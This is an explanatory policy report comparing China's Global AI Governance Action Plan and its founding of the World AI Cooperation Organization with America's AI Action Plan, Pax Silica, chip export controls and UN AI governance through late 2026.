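# China's World AI Cooperation Organization and America's AI Action Plan

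## The background and the events of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its plan for artificial intelligence (AI), "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July, and on the same day its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The American plan aims at technological dominance and at exporting American AI to allies, while the Chinese plan is a programme for international cooperation centred on the United Nations. Twenty-nine countries founded WAICO by treaty in July 2026, and it had 38 founding members when China ratified the treaty that November.

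The United States and China have most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), this leaves many other countries dependent on technologies they neither develop nor fully control. Washington and Beijing both wanted those countries as partners and users of their technology. Both also had a practical reason to set out their terms in the summer of 2025, because President Donald Trump had ordered a plan due in July and China was about to host its annual AI conference.

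### Chips, open models and the routes to AI rules

Since 2022, the United States has used export controls, or legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, to restrict China's access to the advanced semiconductors that companies need to train AI models, GDN Online reported. According to Reuters (2025), the limits cover both high-end AI chips, such as Nvidia's, and chipmaking equipment. Without that equipment, Chinese firms have a harder time making substitutes. The US government says it is worried that the technology could strengthen China's military. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together, so a developer that cannot buy them must use fewer or weaker ones. Chinese companies have still kept producing strong models.

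Many of those models are open-weight. A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as the leading American laboratories mostly do, or publish them so that anyone can download and run the model. Published models appeal to poorer countries because the download usually costs nothing, local engineers can adapt the model to local languages, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. But running it still takes chips, electricity and skilled people, and whoever runs it has to do most of the safety checking. Partly for this reason, Chatham House called the choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones difficult.

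Chinese diplomats also constantly refer to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and to capacity building, which means helping a country gain the skills, equipment and institutions to build, use and govern AI. Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and sits on a UN panel of AI experts, told a UN meeting that countries of the Global South generally lack the ability to evaluate AI systems, audit their security and take part in setting standards (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Song recommended open-source AI as suited to local needs, and it is also the area where Chinese companies have the most to offer.

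Governments can write AI rules through the United Nations, where every state has a seat. This gives the rules a broad claim to legitimacy, but a text that so many parties can agree on tends to be thin. They can also work in smaller clubs, such as the G7 group of rich democracies or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Members of a club find it easier to agree, but other countries may have to live with standards they had no part in drafting. A large state can also legislate at home and let the effects spread. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* uses the term "unilateral extraterritorial regulation" for domestic rules that shape conditions in other jurisdictions. Export controls resemble this, since an American rule limits what a Chinese company may buy. These routes overlap in practice, and by October 2024 *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) was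 already describing a complex web of competing initiatives and high-profile summits.

### From the 2023 initiative to the American order

China had wanted for years to help write global AI rules. Its cabinet, the State Council, declared in a 2017 development plan that China would take an active part in global AI governance. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles favouring an open, inclusive and fair approach. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* dates its publication to just days before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. China attended the summit and argued for inclusive, consensus-based governance through international bodies.

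The United Nations took up AI in earnest in 2024. In September, a UN advisory body recommended that the organisation create a scientific panel on AI, similar to those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Later that month, at the Summit of the Future in New York, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to setting up both. The General Assembly also adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on capacity building that year. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, counted the resolution alongside the Compact as a basis for a global framework. China added its own AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in 2024.

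The United States was then an active participant. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what successive administrations had supported: the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term; the Global Partnership on AI in 2020; the Bletchley Declaration in 2023; and, in 2024, an American-led UN General Assembly resolution and a Council of Europe treaty on AI.

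This changed quickly in 2025. On 23 January, three days after returning to office, Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. The order gave senior officials 180 days to submit an action plan for achieving this. In February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, China signed the closing declaration but the United States declined to, although the text was not binding. According to CSIS, American officials in Paris had not yet rejected global governance of AI as such. They did so explicitly that September.

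### The week of 23 July

The White House released its plan on 23 July. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described it as a blueprint for vastly expanding American AI exports to allies to stay ahead of China.

On Saturday 26 July Li Qiang opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The government-sponsored event has taken place every year since 2018. It is partly a trade fair, and in 2025 more than 800 companies showed their products there. Most were Chinese, but Western companies including Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon also took part. Since 2024 the organisers have paired the conference with a diplomatic gathering, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance.

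Li argued that AI governance was fragmented, that countries differed widely in their regulatory ideas and institutions, and that they should agree on a common framework as soon as possible. Li warned that without coordination, AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The obstacles Li named included a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent. Li did not mention the United States, but the remark about chips obviously referred to the American controls. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Li was also concerned about deepfakes, models that make things up and the proliferation of AI, and called for consensus on how to balance development against security. Li offered to share Chinese experience and products with other countries, especially in the Global South, and to work with them on open-source software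 and hardware.

The proposal for WAICO came in this speech, and the conference released the Chinese plan the same day. That afternoon, Ma Zhaoxu, the deputy foreign minister, told delegates that China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters and that the new body would complement the UN's work. He also said that China would discuss the arrangements with any country interested in joining. At this stage, WAICO had no treaty text or list of members.

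Speakers on the conference's first day included Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for AI, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Elon Musk, who had appeared regularly in earlier years, did not speak. w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* reports that representatives of more than 30 countries attended Ma's roundtable, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, so attendance was not limited to China's friends. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, and Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president who leads the New Development Bank, also took part in the conference.

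China Daily reported more than 1,000 high-level representatives from more than 40 countries and international organisations at the opening. Fudan University in Shanghai later reported more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions at the event as a whole. Neither number is strong evidence of support for WAICO, since a government can attend an AI conference without committing to anything.

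### Whether China was answering the American plan

Most of the evidence suggests that the Shanghai package was not a reply to America's AI Action Plan, even though it was announced three days later.

A press invitation from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2025) office, dated 25 June, gave the forum dates as 26 to 28 July. Also in June, Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers named the conference as an early test of how seriously China's top leaders would engage. On 10 July, Shanghai held a briefing at which the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs answered questions. According to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025), the governance meeting was by then on the programme and more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions had confirmed, including 12 winners of the Nobel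 Prize, the Turing Award and similar honours.

The Foreign Ministry waited until 24 July, the day after the American release, to announce that Li would attend. The timing is weak evidence of a reaction to the American plan, because Li had also opened the 2024 conference, as the ministry recorded in *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), and that conference had also issued a document on global governance, the Shanghai Declaration. The similar names of the two plans don't show imitation either, because China had already called its 2024 capacity-building programme an "action plan".

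Ma's remarks also suggest that work on the Chinese plan began earlier. Ma thanked "all countries" for contributing to its adoption, which implies some consultation abroad before 26 July. The phrase may be partly diplomatic courtesy, as Ma named no contributing country and described no drafting process. Still, three days would be a very short time to write such a plan, clear it through several ministries and show it to foreign governments.

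It is harder to tell when China decided to propose WAICO. Judging by the city's press release, officials at the 10 July briefing mentioned neither the organisation nor the plan. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) reported that, a day after Li's speech, people involved in the matter were still saying that China was "tentatively considering" Shanghai as the seat. This is consistent with an idea that China had long prepared but left open for negotiation, and also with one that its leaders had settled on recently. It seems unlikely that a premier would propose an international organisation on three days' notice, but the date of the decision is not publicly known.

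The most reasonable conclusion is that China had prepared the event, and very probably the plan, before 23 July. Li's staff may have sharpened some lines of the speech after reading the American document, though complaints about chip restrictions would have suited any Chinese speech on AI since 2022. The American date is explained by the 180-day deadline in Trump's order, which fell on 22 July. Beijing has sometimes published near other people's events, as in October 2023, and its officials are unlikely to have minded the contrast, but the two governments' separate schedules are enough to explain the timing.

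### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

In August 2025, a month after the Shanghai conference, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Global Digital Compact had promised. It approved them by consensus after many months of negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. The panel has 40 independent experts who assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Dialogue is an annual meeting at which governments, companies and researchers discuss safety, capacity gaps in developing countries and how national rules might fit together. The Dialogue does not cover military uses of AI.

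The United States and China took opposite positions on the Dialogue almost at once. On 24 September, the day before its formal launch, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In the same debate, Ma, speaking for China, attacked "high fences around a small yard", a reference to the export controls, and called for norms based on international consensus. CSIS found that only the United States pushed back. It judged that the US refusal substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, because meaningful global rules are difficult without the country that leads in the technology. Two American companies, Microsoft and Meta, still joined the launch discussion.

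The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, nine days before WAICO was founded. Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities. The panel presented a preliminary report in which its experts warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). They also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and found that governance was largely voluntary and concentrated at the company level.

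At the meeting, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to remain the main channel and for a focus on capacity building. He defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Jia also invited delegates to that month's conference in Shanghai. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes a massive Chinese delegation of officials and executives in the city over four days, arguing with little opposition that free Chinese models were the future for most of the world.

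The Geneva meeting produced modest results. Participants proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing governance efforts without creating a regulator above states. Costa Rica suggested aiming for a minimum level of compatibility between national systems by 2027, which might include shared terminology, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents. Chatham House thought such technical steps were feasible despite rising tension between the great powers. But it saw no prospect of the process binding Washington or Beijing, or competing with WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

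## America's AI Action Plan and the coalition built on it

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Kratsios signed the introduction with David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. They compared the AI contest to the space race and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. On this view, a country could build the best model and still lose if everyone else used a rival's technology.

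The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They contain more than 90 recommended actions, most with a lead department. These instructions and suggestions to the federal government don't change the law by themselves. Agencies can carry out many of them under existing powers, but others need money from Congress, a new regulation or the agreement of a foreign government.

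### Innovation, infrastructure and safety

The first pillar is mostly about removing obstacles for American companies. The White House asked agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when handing out AI funding. It also wanted the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It supported open-weight models because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can run them in-house, and academics can study the weights. It also saw "geostrategic value" in open models, because they could become global standards and it wanted those standards to be American. The plan proposed modest measures to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models, but left developers to decide whether to publish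 their models.

The second pillar deals with electricity, data centres and chip factories. The White House said American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly built out its grid, and treated this as a direct threat to AI dominance. It proposed exempting many data centre projects from full environmental review, opening federal land for construction, and keeping existing power stations running, then adding new nuclear and geothermal plants. The plan also covered training for electricians and other skilled workers, and data centres secure enough for intelligence agencies. The domestic computing stack was to use American products and contain no technology from foreign adversaries.

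The plan treats safety mostly as a matter of national security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy, includes the White House's admission that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood". Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model risky to use in defence. In response, the plan proposed a research programme on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), control and resistance to attack. It would also develop the science of evaluation and have a unit of the Commerce Department test how useful the most powerful models are for cyberattacks and for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

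The plan is stricter on biosecurity than on AI companies. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the White House asked for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. The government would test frontier models in partnership with their developers, but none of the plan's actions would require a company to get approval before releasing a model.

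### Selling to allies and restricting rivals

Under the plan's third pillar, the United States should sell its full AI technology stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications, to all countries willing to join "America's AI alliance", because promoting AI at home is not enough. The reasoning is that a ministry or hospital that builds its systems on one country's chips and software will find it expensive to switch later, so early sales can secure customers for decades. The White House warned that if American companies failed to meet the demand, these countries would turn to America's rivals.

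To make such sales easier, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose complete packages and would choose among the proposals. Agencies including the Export-Import Bank and the government's development finance corporation would then help arrange the deals. Without this help, a country that wants a working national AI system would have to negotiate separately with a chipmaker, a cloud company and a model developer, and might struggle to pay for it all.

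The White House complained that too many efforts by international bodies had produced burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It also objected to Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Governments often write technical standards into purchasing rules, which favours companies whose products already comply. The plan's passage on these bodies recommended arguing harder inside them for approaches that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence", and did not propose leaving them.

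The plan has one recommended action on exporting the stack and seven on export controls. Two of the seven deal with chips that reach China through other countries. The government would explore using location features on advanced chips to check where they are, and monitor buyers more closely where diversion is likely. A third would extend controls on chipmaking equipment to component sub-systems, because the United States and its allies restrict the major machines but leave many of the parts uncontrolled. A Chinese company could use such parts to maintain old machines or build its own.

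The other four aim to get allies to match American rules. If an American supplier gives up a Chinese order and a Japanese or Dutch competitor takes it, the American company loses the revenue and China still gets the equipment. The White House called this "backfill". It preferred persuasion, but was ready to use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. It also favoured agreements among small groups of countries, rather than relying only on treaty bodies where many states have to agree.

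Selling widely and restricting sales are hard to combine. Every large export of chips creates another place from which someone could resell them or rent them over the internet to a Chinese company. Location checks and monitoring reduce that risk, but they make the American offer slower and more intrusive than a free Chinese model. Threatening allies with tariffs doesn't help recruit them either. The White House's answer, simple in principle, was to give friends everything and adversaries nothing. This depends on knowing who is using each chip, and on the United States itself refusing to sell to China.

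### The export programme and the United Nations

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an executive order instructing the Commerce Department to act on its recommendation for full-stack AI export packages, which led to the American AI Exports Program. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called the programme the country's "signature AI diplomacy initiative". That shows its standing in Washington, but its success depends on signed contracts and working data centres, and it is unclear how many of either it has produced.

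American diplomacy at the UN soon became more confrontational than the plan. The plan advised arguing for American approaches inside international bodies, but in September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A government can lobby in a standards committee while refusing to give any international body authority over AI, but it will have more difficulty shaping a UN process whose purpose it has rejected.

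Helberg has since defended the refusal by contrasting "innovation sovereignty", a country's ability to build and adopt new technology, with the "digital sovereignty" he associates with the UN's Global Digital Compact. According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, Helberg believes the second risks "synchronized mediocrity". China's diplomats use the term "digital sovereignty" approvingly. The State Department needed its own answer for countries worried about dependence, and it developed one outside the UN.

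### Pax Silica

Pax Silica covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Much of the growth came around a second summit in Washington in June 2026. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined that week, and the European Commission signed for the EU, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

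Counts differ slightly because some participants are not formal signatories. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, but Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement instead of signing. Estonia became an observer in June, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). In August, Lithuania's foreign ministry proposed that the country join, along with a plan to cooperate with Washington on critical minerals, according to the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026). Canada and Mexico have not joined.

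The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains very few commitments that anyone could enforce. Its signatories share a vision of closer economic partnership, encourage joint projects and intend to cooperate on investment security. They also agree that they should reduce excessive dependencies and respond to overcapacity and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). The text does not mention China, though these are familiar Western complaints about Chinese industrial policy. It contains no budget, deadlines or procedure for settling disputes. Two days after the first summit, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the declaration as non-binding.

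The declaration also falls well short of the action plan on export controls. The White House wanted allies to adopt American controls, but signatories of Pax Silica recognise only the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. Each country therefore keeps its own rules, which probably made it easier for so many governments to sign.

In return, the declaration promises that members "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full stack. The June summit brought more specific offers, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. They included $50 million in American assistance, a training programme with Stanford University, and Pax Pass, a platform to speed the movement of valuable AI goods between members.

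The State Department had already announced in March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and that it hoped to attract private and sovereign wealth investors. In August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system called the Silicon Highway, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. It is unclear whether this is the same $50 million as in June. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from a small outlet that works from government documents, could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had spent or formally committed. As of 17 November, the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won the Panama contract. The lack of records doesn't prove that the money is missing, but so far most of these benefits have only been announced.

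The coalition's largest physical project is a 16.2-square-kilometre Economic Security Zone planned for New Clark City, north of Manila. The State Department outlined it when the Philippines joined in April 2026. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* describes it as the coalition's first infrastructure project. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that by November, tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the planned hub.

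### The AI Opportunity Statement and access to models

At the June summit the United States also sought signatures for a separate AI policy text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, or AI Opportunity Statement. Thirty-five countries signed it, including some that did not join Pax Silica. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, private investment across borders, and closer cooperation on energy, minerals and chips. They also plan to explore exporting their AI stack jointly, which could turn American allies from customers into fellow suppliers. The statement covers open and closed models.

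MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the signatories' position as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This fairly describes the declaration's direction, but its wording is loose enough for governments with very different laws to accept, and no passage requires a country to repeal a rule or oppose one at the UN. The 35 signatures therefore show that the American message about opportunity appeals to many governments, but they are weak evidence that any of them will regulate less because of it.

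The United States has promised to share the full stack, but its partners may have to wait for the most advanced American models. At the summit, Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing them so that attackers could not use them against those partners, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

This is a serious safety argument, because a model that can find security flaws is also useful to criminals. But acting on it leaves other countries waiting for American decisions about technology they may come to rely on. G7 leaders, meeting in France a week earlier, had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

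On 15 November 2026 a smaller group within Pax Silica went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The seven founders, joined by India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. They agreed to treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). One purpose was to fight unauthorised technology transfer, which is closer to the action plan's aims than anything in the founding text. But the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips,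 did not sign.

### Chip sales to China

American policy on selling chips to China has moved away from the plan's case for denying them to adversaries, a shift that began before the plan came out. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits for China. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

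It later licensed exports of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But few chips arrived at first. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the number of licensed buyers was growing, but deliveries remained negligible amid scrutiny in Washington and Beijing.

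By then Beijing was limiting the trade as well. In August it admitted the first deliveries, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, through import licences granted case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Meanwhile, Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the home market. This weakens a common argument for the sales, that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

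In mid-November 2026, days before Trump was due to visit China, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described divisions within the administration over how to regulate sales of these chips. The new rule closes a way for companies to use restricted chips without importing them, which the action plan's proposals on location and resale would not have fully prevented.

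Three days later, Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the scale of the approvals, citing a committee report. The figure counts approved sales, and deliveries may be far lower. Although licensed direct sales let American officials see who is buying, which is much harder with computing power rented abroad, all four Chinese companies highlighted in the committee report are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing, the risk the controls were meant to address.

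## China's governance plan and the founding of WAICO

China's plan is much shorter than the American one, and it has no lead departments, deadlines or budget. The introduction to the official English version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and gives six principles for governing it. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* lists them as the public good, sovereignty, development, safety, equity and openness. The plan's thirteen points, each a paragraph long, never mention China, the United States or WAICO.

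### What the plan asks for

Almost half of the plan's points are about development and infrastructure. China wanted governments, companies and researchers to build clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity, and to use AI in factories, farming, health care and education. Public services would adopt AI first, with regular safety assessments of the systems they use. China also proposed joint standards for AI's use of energy and water, whereas the American plan would loosen environmental review.

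China also proposed a "unified computing power standard system", which the plan does not define. Software written for one company's AI chips often needs reworking before it runs well on another's. Most developers write for Nvidia's, so common standards could make Chinese chips easier to adopt. The plan's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" would cover American export controls, although it does not name them.

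China wanted open-source developers in different countries to share platforms and technical documentation, make their products compatible and follow common safety guidelines. The plan does not mention model weights, so it gives no assurance that Chinese companies will keep publishing theirs. It also limits the free exchange of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. Each government can decide what is sensitive, and Washington would include advanced chips.

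The data proposals leave governments similar discretion. China favoured a "lawful, orderly and free flow of data" and wanted to explore a global platform for sharing it. Jointly built datasets would help countries whose languages have little digital text, since models learn a language from examples. But requiring the flow to be lawful lets governments keep restricting data exports, as many, including China's, already do.

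The plan relies on three existing bodies for technical standards: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency; the International Organization for Standardization; and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National standards organisations would talk to each other more, and industry would help to write security and ethics standards faster. The White House also wants to work inside such bodies, so the two governments disagree more about what the standards should contain than about where to write them.

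The point on safety is the most detailed. China called for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and "categorized and tiered management", which means stricter rules for riskier systems. Governments would share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. China also wanted more research on making AI interpretable, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

Sharing warnings could be very useful, because a weakness in a widely used model affects every country that runs it. But the plan leaves out what a warning system would need, such as a contact point in each government and a definition of a reportable incident. It also does not specify how capable a model must be before it needs testing. Unlike the American plan, it does not mention biological or chemical weapons. It does not discuss military AI either.

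China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. It asked countries to carry out the Global Digital Compact and to support the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. This part of the plan has advanced furthest, although the commitment is older than the plan.

The plan encourages "leading countries in AI" to help the Global South build infrastructure, set up joint laboratories, run training courses, match buyers with suppliers and create datasets. It also suggests platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. A country without its own testing laboratory could then use another's results, though it would have to trust that laboratory's honesty and skill. China is one of the leading countries, but the plan doesn't specify how much help it or any other country should give.

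### Legal force and sovereignty

The phrase "we need to" occurs about two dozen times in the plan, and "we" could mean China, the conference or the whole world. Most of the other sentences call for, encourage or support something. No government signed the plan, and it has no procedure for checking whether anyone follows it. The American plan doesn't bind other countries either, but Congress or the press can ask the departments leading it what they have done.

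On 17 July 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and other departments issued an action plan on international AI cooperation, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The plan covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development. These departments have their own staff and money, so they are in a better position to act than the unnamed "we" in the 2025 governance plan.

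"Respecting national sovereignty" is one of the 2025 plan's six principles, and the point on the UN also mentions sovereignty, alongside "developmental differences". The plan does not define the term. Another passage supports AI services suited to countries' "national conditions". Together, these passages suggest that each government should decide which AI to buy, how to regulate it and how fast to proceed, without pressure from other states. This is close to the definition of digital sovereignty that China's ambassador gave in Geneva in July 2026.

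A small country can use the principle to resist a supplier's political conditions, but governments can also use it to dismiss foreign criticism of their surveillance or censorship. The plan covers privacy, bias and the rights and interests of women and children, but it does not use the words "human rights".

The principle also makes the safety proposals harder to carry out. China wanted a "widely recognized safety governance framework", which would work best if states accepted common tests and some outside scrutiny. Any government could refuse these as interference. Mutual recognition of safety assessments fits the principle better, because each country would keep its own regulator and choose whose results to accept.

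### From proposal to treaty

In July 2025 Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 1 November Xi Jinping took the proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. At least four of APEC's other 20 economies have since signed the treaty: Brunei, Indonesia, Russia and Vietnam.

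Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that officials in Beijing announced on 17 June 2026, at the launch of a white paper on global governance, that China was stepping up its preparations for the organisation and that all parties were welcome to join. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the organisation as China's response to a call from the Global South to close the digital divide.

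China seems to have recruited members mostly in private. Before the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which drew on reporting by Reuters. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through AI capacity building. The membership fits this account, since Indonesia and Laos signed on the first day, and Brunei and Vietnam followed two weeks later. It is unclear how much the other founders changed China's draft.

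Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the other signatories. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

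Many of the delegations in Shanghai that week did not sign. Official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony and spoke at the conference the next day. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua also reported that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His presence was useful to China, which had promised that the new body would complement the UN's work. Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent organisation rather than a UN agency, though it follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

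Whether WAICO is the first body of its kind, as Xinhua claims, depends on the definition. Governments formed the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, but they did not set it up by treaty as a separate international organisation.

### What the agreement sets up

The agreement gives WAICO the broad purpose of promoting international cooperation and global governance on AI and keeping its development "beneficial, safe and fair". The RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, gives the clearest list of functions. According to its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), WAICO will harmonise technical standards, ensure that different systems work together and support open-source development.

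The Russian government described the same functions a little more weakly. According to the Russian news agency Prime, the government said WAICO is to make standards more consistent, promote compatibility and encourage open-source work. Neither list includes a power to impose a standard on a member or to inspect anyone's models. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds joint research and technological exchange to the aims.

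WAICO's work on standards could overlap with that of the bodies China endorsed in its 2025 plan. WAICO might write its own standards, or its members might agree on a position and take it to the ITU, where each state has one vote. The second option would be easier and probably more effective, since companies already follow ITU standards and 38 governments voting together would have some influence.

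China and Russia have announced WAICO's purposes and seat, but their announcements contain nothing about its governing bodies, voting rules or funding. They also leave out whether its decisions can bind members and how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

China's control over WAICO will depend partly on how the organisation is funded and staffed and how it allocates votes. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts, China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. If WAICO instead gives each member one vote, China will have the same formal voting power as a small member such as Dominica. Even then, China would have much more influence than its single vote suggests if it paid most of the budget and supplied many of the staff.

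### Xi's speech and the training places

Xi opened the conference in person for the first time on 17 July. He called WAICO's creation "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and a response to the Global South. He also said China would improve its own laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe and controllable.

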